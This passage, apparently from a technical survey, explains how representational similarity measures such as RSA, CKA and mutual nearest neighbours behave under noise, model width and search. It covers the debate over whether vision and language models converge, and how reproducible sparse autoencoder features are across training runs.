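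Yoshino therefore used squared overlaps. For every pair of units, one from each network, Yoshino averages the product of their outputs over M inputs and squares the result. The squares are then summed and divided by the number of units N, and N/M is subtracted because unrelated networks would score about that much by chance. Normalising by each network's overlap with itself gives a measure that Yoshino calls "very similar" to CKA. The main difference is that it corrects for chance instead of centring. In simulations, students that reproduced the teacher's training outputs resembled the teacher most near the input and output layers and least in the middle.

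RSA and CKA are closely related too. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, write both as cosines between the two representations' dot-product tables after processing. CKA centres each table, while RSA with a Pearson correlation drops the diagonal and subtracts the average of the remaining entries.

CKA therefore keeps the diagonal, which holds each item's squared distance from the average item, while RSA discards it. In the four-item example, the diagonal contributes 100 of the 128 in CKA's numerator. Dropping it lowers the cosine from 0.47 to 0.16, and then subtracting the average of the remaining entries lowers it to −0.04. This last value equals the Pearson correlation between the squared distances because all four items lie equally far from the average item.

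In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the neuroscientist Alex Williams writes that RSA and CKA are formally equivalent once RSA includes a mean-centring step. This holds for a version of RSA that keeps the diagonal of the dot-product table and compares the centred tables by cosine. The usual version with a Pearson correlation is a different measure.

### Noise in brain recordings

A network without random components gives the same activations each time it processes an image, but a brain scanner gives a different pattern each time. This noise makes the measured distances between patterns too large. Let δ be the true difference between two items' patterns and ε the noise in the measured difference. The measured squared distance is ‖δ + ε‖². If the noise averages zero, the average of this squared distance is ‖δ‖² plus the average of ‖ε‖², so two items with identical true patterns appear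 some distance apart.

If noise adds the same amount to every distance, it doesn't change a Pearson correlation. But a researcher may have fewer usable recordings of one item, which inflates all the distances to that item. Items recorded one after the other may also share some noise, which makes them look more similar than they are.

Cross-validation removes the bias by never multiplying a measurement's noise by itself. The researcher takes the measured difference between two items in one scanning run and its dot product with the difference measured in another run:

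(δ + ε₁) · (δ + ε₂)

The noise in the two runs is independent, so the product of their measurements averages to ‖δ‖². Suppose the true difference is zero and the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Squaring one measurement always gives 1, but multiplying measurements from two runs gives 1 and −1 equally often, which correctly averages to 0. Individual estimates can be negative, even though a real squared distance can't be, and the average would be wrong without these negative values.

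The estimates also vary more, because the researcher no longer uses the products within each run. With M runs, the part of the variance caused by noise alone is M/(M − 1) times as large, so it is twice as large with two runs but only 9% larger with twelve.

Diedrichsen and colleagues tested the effect of correlated noise by simulating recordings of four items that contained only noise, with a correlation of 0.15 between neighbours in the sequence. One model grouped items 1 and 2 together and items 3 and 4 together. The other grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Since there was no signal, each model should have won half the time. With Pearson correlation and ordinary distances, the first model won in about 77% of runs, because both of its groups consisted of neighbours, whose correlated noise made them look similar. With the cosine and cross-validated distances, each model won exactly 50% of the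 time.

When the data contained a signal from one of the models, correlation picked the correct model 65% of the time, however many runs the data were divided into. The cosine with cross-validated distances was less accurate with two runs but more accurate with more than two. Correlation did better when the noise was independent across items, though its advantage shrank as the number of runs grew. Correlation failed completely when the two models had the same groups and differed only in the ratio of within-group to between-group distances, because subtracting the average distance removed the information needed to tell them apart.

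Noise also makes the entries of a distance table depend on one another. If noise pushes the measured cat pattern away from the others, the cat–dog and cat–car distances both grow. When all the true distances are zero and the noise is independent and equally strong for every item, two distances have a correlation of 0.25 if they share an item and zero otherwise. The distances therefore tend to grow or shrink together, and with 40 items, their common level varies 40 times as much as most other patterns in the table. A plain cosine gives all these patterns the same weight.

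Diedrichsen and colleagues therefore whiten the distances before taking the cosine. Let d be the measured distances, m the model's distances and V the covariance that noise would produce among the distances if all the true distances were zero. The whitened unbiased cosine is

dᵀV⁻¹m / √((dᵀV⁻¹d)(mᵀV⁻¹m))

where d comes from cross-validation. In simulations based on three published brain-imaging experiments, whitening substantially improved the choice between models. In many cases it came close to the theoretical best for the simulated data. Earlier work by the group had found that ignoring the correlations led to 3–12% fewer correct decisions.

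The same formula connects the whitened cosine to linear CKA. Diedrichsen and colleagues prove that the two are equal when the distances are ordinary squared distances and the noise is independent and equal. In the four-item example, whitening lowers the cosine between the distance tables from 0.79 to 0.47, the CKA score calculated earlier. The whitened unbiased cosine is therefore a version of CKA without the bias from measurement noise.

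A high value may not indicate a close match. Diedrichsen and colleagues report that most models score close to 1, and they suggest comparing each model with one that places all items equally far apart. In the four-item example, the table for such a model scores 0.70 against System A, compared with 0.47 for System B. Standard CKA is also unreliable when units greatly outnumber items, which is the subject of *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024).

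### What else can change the score

Directions with high variance have a large effect on CKA. If items spread ten times as widely along one direction as along another in both systems, that direction has 100 times the variance and up to 10,000 times the weight in CKA's numerator. In the six-item example from the previous section, where the systems shared only the large distinction, CKA is 40,000/40,016, or 0.9996. The Procrustes score was 0.98, so CKA reflects the disagreement on the small distinction even less.

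RSA with Euclidean distances has the same weakness. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) applied this method to many pairs of small networks trained on the same or different tasks. Ideally, networks trained on the same two tasks would score highest, followed by those with one task in common. According to the paper, RSA can mislead when some features drive the representation more than others, even if the network computes them all.

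Duplicated units can also lower the score without any difference in what the networks compute. Yamins and Nayebi imagine two networks that use the same two features. One has M copies of the first feature and one copy of the second, and the other has the reverse. Each divides the output weights among the copies, so the two networks compute the same function. If the features are uncorrelated and equally strong, their CKA is

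2M / (M² + 1)

which is 0.8 for two copies and 0.2 for ten, and approaches zero as M grows. With four copies it is 0.47, as in the four-item example, because four copies of a unit have the same effect on the table as doubling its output.

There are other ways for networks with the same function to have different tables:

- *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses networks with several layers but no nonlinearities. As the weights wandered among settings that computed the same function, RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably. They were stable only for solutions with the smallest possible weights or the smallest possible representations, because each of these conditions determines a unique table. Even then, networks of one kind did not match those of the other perfectly.
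- Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show that symmetries in the inputs allow equally good codes that are not rotations of one another. An example of such a symmetry is a set of compass directions in which none is special. Random variation during training can make a network drift between these codes, so its similarity table changes while its function does not.

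Systems that work differently can have similar tables if the items are badly chosen. *Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations* describes how Dujmović and colleagues demonstrated this "mimic effect" in 2022. One system judged similarity by distance and the other by angle. Their tables correlated strongly on items for which distance and angle agreed, and poorly on another set.

Ordinary photographs may cause the same problem, since objects with similar shapes often have similar textures. A network that relies on texture could then produce a table similar to that of a brain that relies on shape. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* reports high RSA scores between simulated systems that classify objects in qualitatively different ways. It argues that the image sets in current research probably contain such confounds, and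 proposes altering the images so that the competing explanations predict different tables.

A brain recording also captures only some of the neurons. Suppose a brain area has four patches of equal strength whose centred tables are at right angles to one another. A calculation by Yamins and Nayebi then gives a cosine of 1/√4 = 0.5 between the table from one patch and the table for the whole area. Recording more neurons from that patch reduces the random error but doesn't bring the score closer to 1.

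Because so many things influence the score, different measures can rank models differently. Soni and colleagues (2024) scored a collection of networks against brain data using RSA, CKA and linear maps fitted by ridge regression. Yamins and Nayebi report that, across networks, the scores correlated at 0.73 for ridge and RSA, 0.67 for ridge and CKA, and 0.64 for RSA and CKA. If the scores were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.64 would mean that RSA and CKA ranked about 28% of pairs of networks in opposite orders. A claim that one network is the most brain-like therefore needs to hold under more than one measure. Williams likewise recommends reporting several measures instead of ranking models by one.

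### When RSA and CKA agree

Yamins and Nayebi explain why RSA and CKA usually rise and fall together. If two networks use the same features and differ only in how strongly or how often each feature appears, both scores depend on the same feature weights. The measures process these weights differently, so they can still rank networks differently. Redundant features that appear in only one network increase the disagreement between the measures.

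They also show how to remove these differences. For each essential feature, they build a table from its activity across the items and divide it by the feature's squared length. Averaging these tables gives every feature equal weight, regardless of its strength or number of copies. In the four-item example, the corrected tables are identical, and RSA and CKA both equal 1.

For this correction, they prove that RSA and CKA both equal 1 when two networks are exactly related by linear maps just before and just after a nonlinearity. The proof requires that neither network has redundant units and that the task makes real use of each unit's nonlinearity. If the linear relation is only approximate, both scores approach 1 as the error shrinks. It is not yet known whether trained networks and brains meet these conditions. The correction also requires knowing which features are essential, which is difficult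 even for an artificial network.

Without the correction, a linear CKA close to 1 guarantees that a rotation with one scale factor maps most of one system's variance onto the other's, so ridge regression must also fit well. The guarantee applies only to total variance, so the two systems in the six-item example can have a CKA of 0.9996 and still differ completely on a minor distinction. However, ridge regression can fit well without a high CKA, as in the networks with duplicated features.

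This asymmetry matters when choosing a measure for predicting behaviour. Bo and colleagues (2024) found that RSA and CKA tracked similarities in networks' behaviour better than ridge regression did. Yamins and Nayebi object that the collection included networks with random weights. Training changes both a network's behaviour and the feature weights that affect RSA and CKA, whereas a linear map can absorb some of the changes in feature weights. Yamins and Nayebi predict that ridge regression will do better among networks that all perform a hard task well, but have not tested this.

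## How chance, model width and searching raise the score

A cosine of 0.2 can be strong evidence that two vectors are related, or no evidence. It depends on how many coordinates the vectors have, how evenly the data are spread across them, and how many candidates the researcher tried before reporting the best one.

### The cosine between random directions

Let u be a fixed direction in a space with d coordinates, and let v be a vector of length 1 that points in a random direction. Rotating both together leaves their cosine unchanged, so we can turn the space until u lies along the first axis. The cosine is then just v's first coordinate. This coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is 0. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, and on average they are equally large, so each one averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of

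1/√d

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.036 for d = 768, a common width for language and image models. At that width, about 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.07 and 0.07. A cosine of 0.2 would be very surprising for a pair the researcher had picked in advance.

It is less surprising after a search. Suppose the researcher compares one direction with N random candidates and keeps the highest cosine. The probability that a single random cosine exceeds t is at most e^(−dt²/2), so on average at most N e^(−dt²/2) candidates exceed t. This number falls to 1 when

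t = √(2 ln N / d)

For N = 16,384 and d = 768, the best candidate should reach about 0.16. The formula slightly overestimates this value, and a more accurate approximation from Gröger, Wen and Brbić's *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives 0.14.

The best score rises slowly with the number of pairs searched, N, because the formula depends on the logarithm of N. For the 100 million pairs between two sets of 10,000 features, it gives a best cosine of 0.22. If the directions are spread evenly over 768 coordinates, searching alone therefore can't produce the 0.7 that researchers often require to call two features a match.

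### Why real data behave as if they had fewer dimensions

Real vectors are rarely spread evenly. Besides crowding around a common average, which raises the mean cosine, they vary much more along some directions than others. Let p₁, p₂, …, p_d be the shares of the total variance along the principal directions. The participation ratio,

PR = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_d²)

is a measure of effective dimension. It equals d when all the shares are equal and 1 when a single direction has all the variance. For two unrelated vectors from the same centred set, the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly 1/√PR instead of 1/√d.

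Suppose 25 of 768 directions share half the variance equally and the other 743 share the rest equally. The participation ratio is then about 97, so the standard deviation of the cosine between unrelated vectors rises from 0.036 to 0.10, and the highest cosine among 16,384 candidates rises from 0.16 to roughly 0.4. Parupudi found 41% of the variance in one coordinate of GPT-2. The participation ratio there can't exceed 1/0.41², or about 6, so cosines of 0.4 between unrelated sentences would be common even after centring.

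This correction applies when both vectors lie in the same coordinates, for example after a researcher has fitted a map. If the two systems are oriented at random relative to each other, the spread is 1/√d on average, no matter how uneven each system is.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found evidence that width is a poor guide to effective dimension. Across 30 models, the directions that sparse autoencoders learned were closer to perpendicular in wider models, as the 1/√d rule suggests, but the models' raw vectors showed no such trend. It is safer to measure the chance level from the spread of cosines between mismatched items than to calculate it from d.

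### Why unrelated similarity tables agree

Linear CKA, the cosine between two centred similarity tables, has a much higher chance level. Its tables keep the diagonal, whose entries are positive in every system. When coordinates greatly outnumber items, random items are nearly at right angles to one another, so the off-diagonal entries are close to zero while the diagonal entries are large. Two unrelated systems then have almost the same table, and their CKA approaches 1.

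Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of CKA over all the ways of shuffling one system's items:

average CKA = √(PR_A × PR_B) / (n − 1)

PR_A and PR_B are the participation ratios of the two systems' n centred vectors. For n random vectors from an evenly spread distribution, the participation ratio is about nd/(n + d), which is less than d because a finite sample is never perfectly even. Putting this into the formula gives a baseline of about d/(n + d):

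| Width | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

A lower effective dimension reduces the chance baseline for CKA, although it increases chance cosines between single vectors. Two systems with participation ratios of 40 and 60 on 1,000 items have an average CKA of 0.05 by chance. The d/(n + d) rule is therefore close to a worst case for real data.

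Some measures avoid the problem. RSA with a rank correlation stays near 0 for unrelated systems at every width, because it leaves out the diagonal and removes the average of the other entries. An "unbiased" version of CKA sets the diagonals to zero and corrects for the centring. Shi and colleagues show that its average over shuffles is exactly 0.

Gröger and colleagues call the rise of the baseline with d the width confounder, and they prove that it also affects systems that do have something in common. Suppose each coordinate in one system has a correlation of ρ with its counterpart in the other, and the coordinates are otherwise independent. With unlimited items, CKA would be ρ². With n items it is about

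(nρ² + d) / (n + d)

For ρ = 0.5, d = 768 and n = 1,000, this is 0.58, although the true value is 0.25. Widening both systems without adding items pushes the score towards 1. Gröger and colleagues tested this effect on pairs of image models from the same family, using the same 1,024 images each time. CKA's chance level rose with the pair's combined width (correlation 0.88).

Searching over layers also raises the score. Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Models with 24 and 32 layers give 768 pairs. If the pairs were independent and their chance scores followed a normal distribution, the highest score would lie about three standard deviations above the average. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but deeper models still have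 more pairs to search. In a simulation with pure noise, Gröger and colleagues found that the highest CKA was greater for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

### Measuring the baseline by shuffling

Instead of deriving a formula for each measure, Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level from the data. Their procedure works for any similarity score with a known maximum:

1. Compute the score for the correctly paired items.
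2. Shuffle the order of the items in one system and compute the score again. Do this K times, with a new shuffle each time. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.
3. Put the true score and the K shuffled scores in order, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. With K = 200, this is the 191st of 201 values.
4. Set the calibrated score to 0 if the true score s is at or below τ, and otherwise to (s − τ) / (s_max − τ), where s_max is the highest possible score, usually 1.
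5. If the reported score is the best of many layer pairs, run the whole search inside every shuffle. Apply the same shuffle to all layers of a model, and use the best score from each shuffle to set the threshold.

In the example with a true CKA of 0.25, the raw score is 0.576 and the chance level is 0.434. Rescaling gives (0.576 − 0.434) / (1 − 0.434) = 0.25, which is the true value. The actual threshold would lie slightly above the chance average, so the calibrated score would be slightly lower.

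The fifth step matters because calibrating each layer pair separately and then choosing the best one still inflates the result. The procedure also gives a p-value of (1 + n) / (K + 1), where n is the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the true one.

Shuffling assumes that any item could equally have been paired with any other. If the items include ten photographs of each object, the shuffles have to take these groups into account. Passing the test shows that the correct pairing matters, but it does not show that training is the reason. Khaous and Wisniewski found a rank correlation of 0.50 for untrained speech networks. Random pairing gives 0 on average, so calibration would have left nearly all of that score.

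### Do capable models converge?

These corrections are central to a dispute about whether models are coming to represent the world in the same way. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge towards a shared statistical model of reality as they grow more capable, even when they train on different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their main test gave vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions.

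They scored each pair of models by mutual nearest neighbours. For each item, the researcher finds the k closest other items in each system, often by cosine, and counts how many are in both lists:

score = average over items of (number of shared neighbours / k)

If a picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model have three items in common, the picture-caption pair scores 0.3. With k neighbours and n pairs, two unrelated models score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.0098 for k = 10 and n = 1,024. This average doesn't depend on model width, because the score uses only the order of the distances.

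Huh and colleagues found that stronger language models shared more neighbours with vision models. Bangachev and colleagues point out that Huh and colleagues saw only "a very weak trend" when they used CKA.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the test on 204 pairs of vision and language models and applied their calibration. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the language model's ability and the pair's score:

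| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but that the evidence for a shared global arrangement mostly disappears. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. When they used a version of CKA that gives weight only to close pairs, even the distances between nearby items did not match across models.

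Calibration removed most of the growth in global similarity, but all 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure. The remaining correlation of 0.45 for linear CKA also suggests that some of the trend survived.

### Neighbours, trees and distances

Mutual nearest neighbours is a local measure that uses only the identity of the neighbours, while CKA is global and uses numerical similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* tries to separate these two differences with a global measure that ignores distances. It connects all the items in each system by the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that the two trees share.

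The tree score also rose with model ability after calibration, and its rank correlation with the nearest-neighbour score was 0.97 across the 204 pairs. Both scores fell when the lengths of the shared links also had to match. With a fairly loose tolerance, the neighbour score kept 39% of its value and the tree score 35%. With a tolerance ten times stricter, both kept about 6%. On this evidence, models are much more alike in which items they group together than in how far apart they place them, at both scales.

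The evidence for agreement at the global scale is weaker than it looks. Shi and colleagues prove that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the vision and language models they studied, these made up about 88% of the links that the trees shared, so the tree score largely repeats a nearest-neighbour score with k = 1. The trees shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number increased with model size.

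Distances can also disagree fairly harmlessly, when one system's distances are an increasing function of the other's, such as their squares. CKA then falls, even though every item keeps the same neighbours and the two trees are identical. Shi and colleagues prove that two standard training objectives can produce this pattern in a simplified model where both learners recover the same underlying relation.

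Bangachev and colleagues offer another explanation. In their model, each item has a small set of attributes, and every network represents the item as a weighted sum of attribute directions. Items that share many attributes are close together in any good network, but the larger distances depend on how much weight each network gives each attribute. As they would expect, the sparse features they extracted from different models often agreed better than the raw vectors did.

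Bangachev and colleagues also doubt that the width effect is purely an artefact. A wider network has more room to keep its attribute directions at right angles, which reduces interference between them and could make two wide networks genuinely more alike. The baseline could also rise with width at the same time. Shuffling measures the baseline on the models' actual vectors, so it doesn't rely on the assumption of random data that Bangachev and colleagues criticise.

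### How fine is the agreement?

An item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items are the closest 1%, but they may not be very similar to it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the original 1,024 items as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. For the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score with ten neighbours (k = 10) fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. When k grew with the collection, so that it always covered the closest 1%, the score stayed stable.

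Koepke and colleagues explain the fall in the score using pictures of cars as an example. In a small collection, any other car may be the nearest neighbour in both models. In a large one, the nearest neighbour in the image model is a car in the same pose, while in the language model it is a caption that names the same make. A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level, but they argue that two converged representations should agree at every level of detail.

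Shi and colleagues reply that keeping k fixed in a larger collection makes the test stricter, so at least part of the fall comes from the change of scale. They are right, and this is largely what Koepke and colleagues mean by calling the original agreement coarse. The best evidence from Koepke and colleagues is a control in which pairs of models that both used images, or both used text, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. Fine agreement is therefore possible, but pairs of one image model and one text model lacked it.

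Longer captions closed only part of the gap. With detailed descriptions of ImageNet photographs, CKA between vision and language models reached 83–92% of its value between vision models, but RSA reached only 51–58%. Koepke and colleagues attribute the difference to CKA's emphasis on the few directions with the most variance, where the two kinds of model agree best.

They also tested 55 language models, including recent ones. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 levelled off instead of continuing the original trend. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to ordinary text prediction.

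In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) argue that the usual method, which takes a language model's vectors while it reads a caption, understates the agreement. Isola and Cheung also co-authored the original hypothesis. Wang and colleagues let the model continue the caption for 128 tokens and averaged its vectors over the continuation, which raised its nearest-neighbour score with DINOv2. Asking the model to imagine seeing the scene raised the score further, and larger models scored higher. Adding random visual words to the captions lowered the score, so the gain didn't come from visual vocabulary alone. They averaged over all layers instead of searching for the best pair, which avoids the depth effect. But they used about 1,000 items and k = 10, so the objection about coarse neighbours still applies.

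### Can calibration remove a real trend?

Whether calibration removes the CKA trend is disputed. When a researcher calibrates the best score over all layers, the threshold tends to follow the layer pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair that matches best. Suppose a small model's best CKA with some vision model is 0.40 and a large model's is 0.45, and the layers that produce these scores have a chance level of 0.10. Calibrated on those layers alone, the large model scores higher, at 0.39 against 0.33. Now suppose the large model also has an unrelated layer with a high effective dimension and a chance level of 0.30. Its calibrated score falls to (0.45 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.21, below the small model's 0.33, and the trend reverses.

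Shi and colleagues found such a reversal in LLaMA-1, a family of language models. Calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict the drop from each model's own vectors, without comparing models. When they fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. They therefore consider global convergence an open question.

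This is a serious objection to reading much into the calibrated CKA trend, but it doesn't explain everything. Unbiased CKA has a chance level of 0 at every layer, so calibration should hardly affect it, yet its trend also disappeared in the analysis by Gröger and colleagues. Fixing the layers in advance is also a problem, because the chosen layers may not be the ones that correspond.

It is also uncertain whether agreement should rise with ability. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, studied pairs of simple linear networks that learned the same rule from separate noisy data. They derived a formula for the correlation between what the two networks learn, which is a normalised dot product like the cosine. With α training examples per input dimension and equally strong signal and noise, the correlation is 0.17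 for α = 0.5, 0.08 for α = 0.9 and 0.80 for α = 5. More data can therefore make the networks less alike. Agreement rises until α is about 0.6, falls to a minimum at α = 1, where the networks have just enough parameters to fit every example, and then rises again. Nonlinear networks behaved similarly. In both linear and nonlinear networks, better performance on new data did not always go with stronger agreement.

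The evidence best supports the claim that vision and language models share coarse neighbourhoods well beyond chance, and that this sharing increased with language ability within the model families that Huh and colleagues tested. There is much weaker evidence that distances match or that the models agree on fine detail across images and text.

### A calibrated cosine for single records

A baseline can also come from other items in the same comparison. Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, use one to test machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training records from a model without retraining it. They compare the unlearned model with a reference model trained from scratch without those records. For each record, they take the cosine between its last hidden-layer vectors in the two models. Their main score is

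average cosine of the forgotten records − median cosine of the retained records

A value of 0 should mean that the unlearned model treats both kinds of record alike, and a negative value should mean that traces of the forgotten records remain.

Cosma and Finke fit no map between the models, so the cosines are meaningful only if the models share coordinates. To make them share coordinates, they start the original model and the reference from the same random weights and train each on all its data at once. The models then stay close enough for nearly all the cosines to be near 1. But when the models were trained in small random batches, as is usual, the score changed sign for three of the four unlearning methods.

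In the main experiments, on ten tabular datasets, all four methods passed the standard tests of a model's outputs. But the score was negative for every method at every size of forgotten set, ranging from −0.0047 to −0.0008, and it differed significantly from 0 in 10 of the 12 cases.

Those results depend heavily on subtracting the retained records' median cosine from the forgotten records' average. A minority of retained records have unusually low cosines, which pulls their average below their median by about as much as the reported gaps. Forgotten records with the same spread of cosines would therefore also get a negative score. When Cosma and Finke subtracted the retained records' average instead, 5 of the 12 gaps changed sign. On a simpler significance test, all 12 gaps were significant with the median, but only 3 were with the average.

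They checked that the original score centres on 0 for pairs of reference models, which had not undergone unlearning. But those pairs started from different random weights, so they didn't share coordinates and their cosines may not have had the same lopsided spread. A better control would compare an unlearned model with its reference on randomly chosen retained records, using the same average and median.

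## Matching the feature directions of sparse autoencoders

Researchers name and edit the features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns, and use them to explain what a model does. If a second training run on the same activations finds different features, the explanations may reflect the run more than the model. To check whether the features recur, researchers train several SAEs with different random seeds, which set the starting weights, and compute the cosines between their feature directions.

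### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let h be a layer's representation of one token, with d coordinates. An SAE has m features, usually many more than d. Its encoder computes an activation zᵢ for each feature, and its decoder adds up the features' directions in proportion to their activations:

zᵢ = σ(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

The encoder vector eᵢ determines when feature i is active. The decoder direction dᵢ is what the feature adds to the reconstruction ĥ when it is active. The function σ makes most activations zero and the rest positive. Training brings ĥ close to h while keeping few features active. Some SAEs limit the number of active features with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the activations. TopK SAEs instead keep only the k largest activations for each token.

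Suppose three features have the decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The representation (3, 4) equals 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, and also 5 times the third. An L1 penalty favours using the third feature alone, because the activations then sum to 5 instead of 7. A TopK SAE with k = 1 can reconstruct the vector exactly only by using the third feature.

Two SAEs trained on the same layer reconstruct the same vectors, so they share coordinates: the fifth entry of every decoder direction refers to the same unit of the model in both SAEs. Cosines between their directions are therefore meaningful without a fitted map, which SAEs from different models would need. Stretching the layer's coordinates unevenly would still change a cosine of 0.7, but not a cosine of 1, since parallel vectors stay parallel.

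The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one SAE need not correspond to feature 12 in another. Researchers therefore have to pair the features before they can count matches.

### Pairing the features

The simplest method gives each feature in SAE A its best match, the feature in SAE B with the highest cosine. Several features in A can then have the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine. Suppose each SAE has two features with these cosines:

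| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Suppose sparse autoencoder A has features A1 and A2, and sparse autoencoder B has features B1 and B2. A1 has a cosine of 0.9 with B1 and 0.5 with B2, while A2 has a cosine of 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Matching each of A's features to its closest feature in B pairs both with B1, and the average cosine is 0.85. The Hungarian algorithm uses each feature only once and maximizes the total cosine. It pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because 0.5 + 0.8 is more than 0.9 + 0.1, and the average falls to 0.65. If a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7, the first method finds a match for both of A's features, and the Hungarian algorithm finds one only for A2.

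Such conflicts are rare in practice. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the two methods matched almost the same set of features, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.978.

The mean maximum cosine is the average of the best-match cosines. Brzozowski and Chung trace its use for SAEs to an interim research report that Lee Sharkey and colleagues posted in 2022. The average is 0.7 whether every feature has a cosine of 0.7 or half have 1 and half have 0.4, so many researchers count the features above a threshold instead.

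The customary cosine threshold for counting a feature as shared is 0.7. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, run the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder vectors, and they call a feature shared if both runs choose the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues require only a decoder cosine of 0.7.

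A cosine of 0.7 is far higher than a search through random directions would produce at usual widths, but it is still a loose standard for calling two directions the same. The two directions are 46 degrees apart, and only 49% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 features each on the output of one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random seed. The cosines between matched features had two peaks. Some features had close counterparts in the other SAE, while "orphan" features were matched with largely unrelated ones. By the strict rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features, and SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

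When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAE training runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell only slowly as they added runs, and it seemed to be leveling off above zero.

Some orphans are meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature and tested how well the description predicted when the feature was active. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. Its partner in the other SAE, with a cosine of only 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words. Shared features scored higher on average, but a single run evidently misses some features that people can interpret. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is one useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

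The share also depends on the SAE's design and training. It fell as Paulo and Belrose added features or allowed more of them to be active at once, and it rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Position*. TopK SAEs trained on a language model's activations had an average absolute cosine of about 0.80 after Hungarian matching. This average is compatible with a share of 42%, because the share counts only features above a threshold. But Song and colleagues also found TopK SAEs more consistent than SAEs with an L1 penalty, the opposite of what Paulo and Belrose found. One possible explanation, reported by Brzozowski and Chung, is that the SAEs had different numbers of dead features. A dead feature is never active, so training barely moves it from its random starting point,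 and counting such features makes an SAE look less consistent.

Song and colleagues also present a theoretical guarantee that two SAEs will have the same directions, apart from order and scale, if both reconstruct the data perfectly with k active features per input and different sparse combinations never give the same vector. The guarantee requires data that include a particular set of k × C(m, k)² examples, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of m. For 16,384 features and k = 64, that is more than 10³⁶⁰ examples. Real SAEs train on about a billion tokens and never reconstruct them perfectly. The condition is sufficient and may not be necessary, but we can infer little from the theorem about SAEs of practical size.

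Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a direction whose cosine with it was at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

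The 75% is much higher than the 42% on Pythia, but Gerasimov and colleagues used half as many features, a different model and a different position in the network, and they didn't require the encoder vectors to match.

They also compared types of SAE with about 60 active features per token:

| Type of SAE | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 83% | 0.3% | 81% |
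| TopK | 89% | 10% | 52% |
| HierarchicalTopK, trained at several values of k | 88% | 3% | 72% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each feature | 88% | 3% | 62% |

The L1 penalty gave the most stable features here too, but the worst reconstruction. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features in TopK SAEs, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

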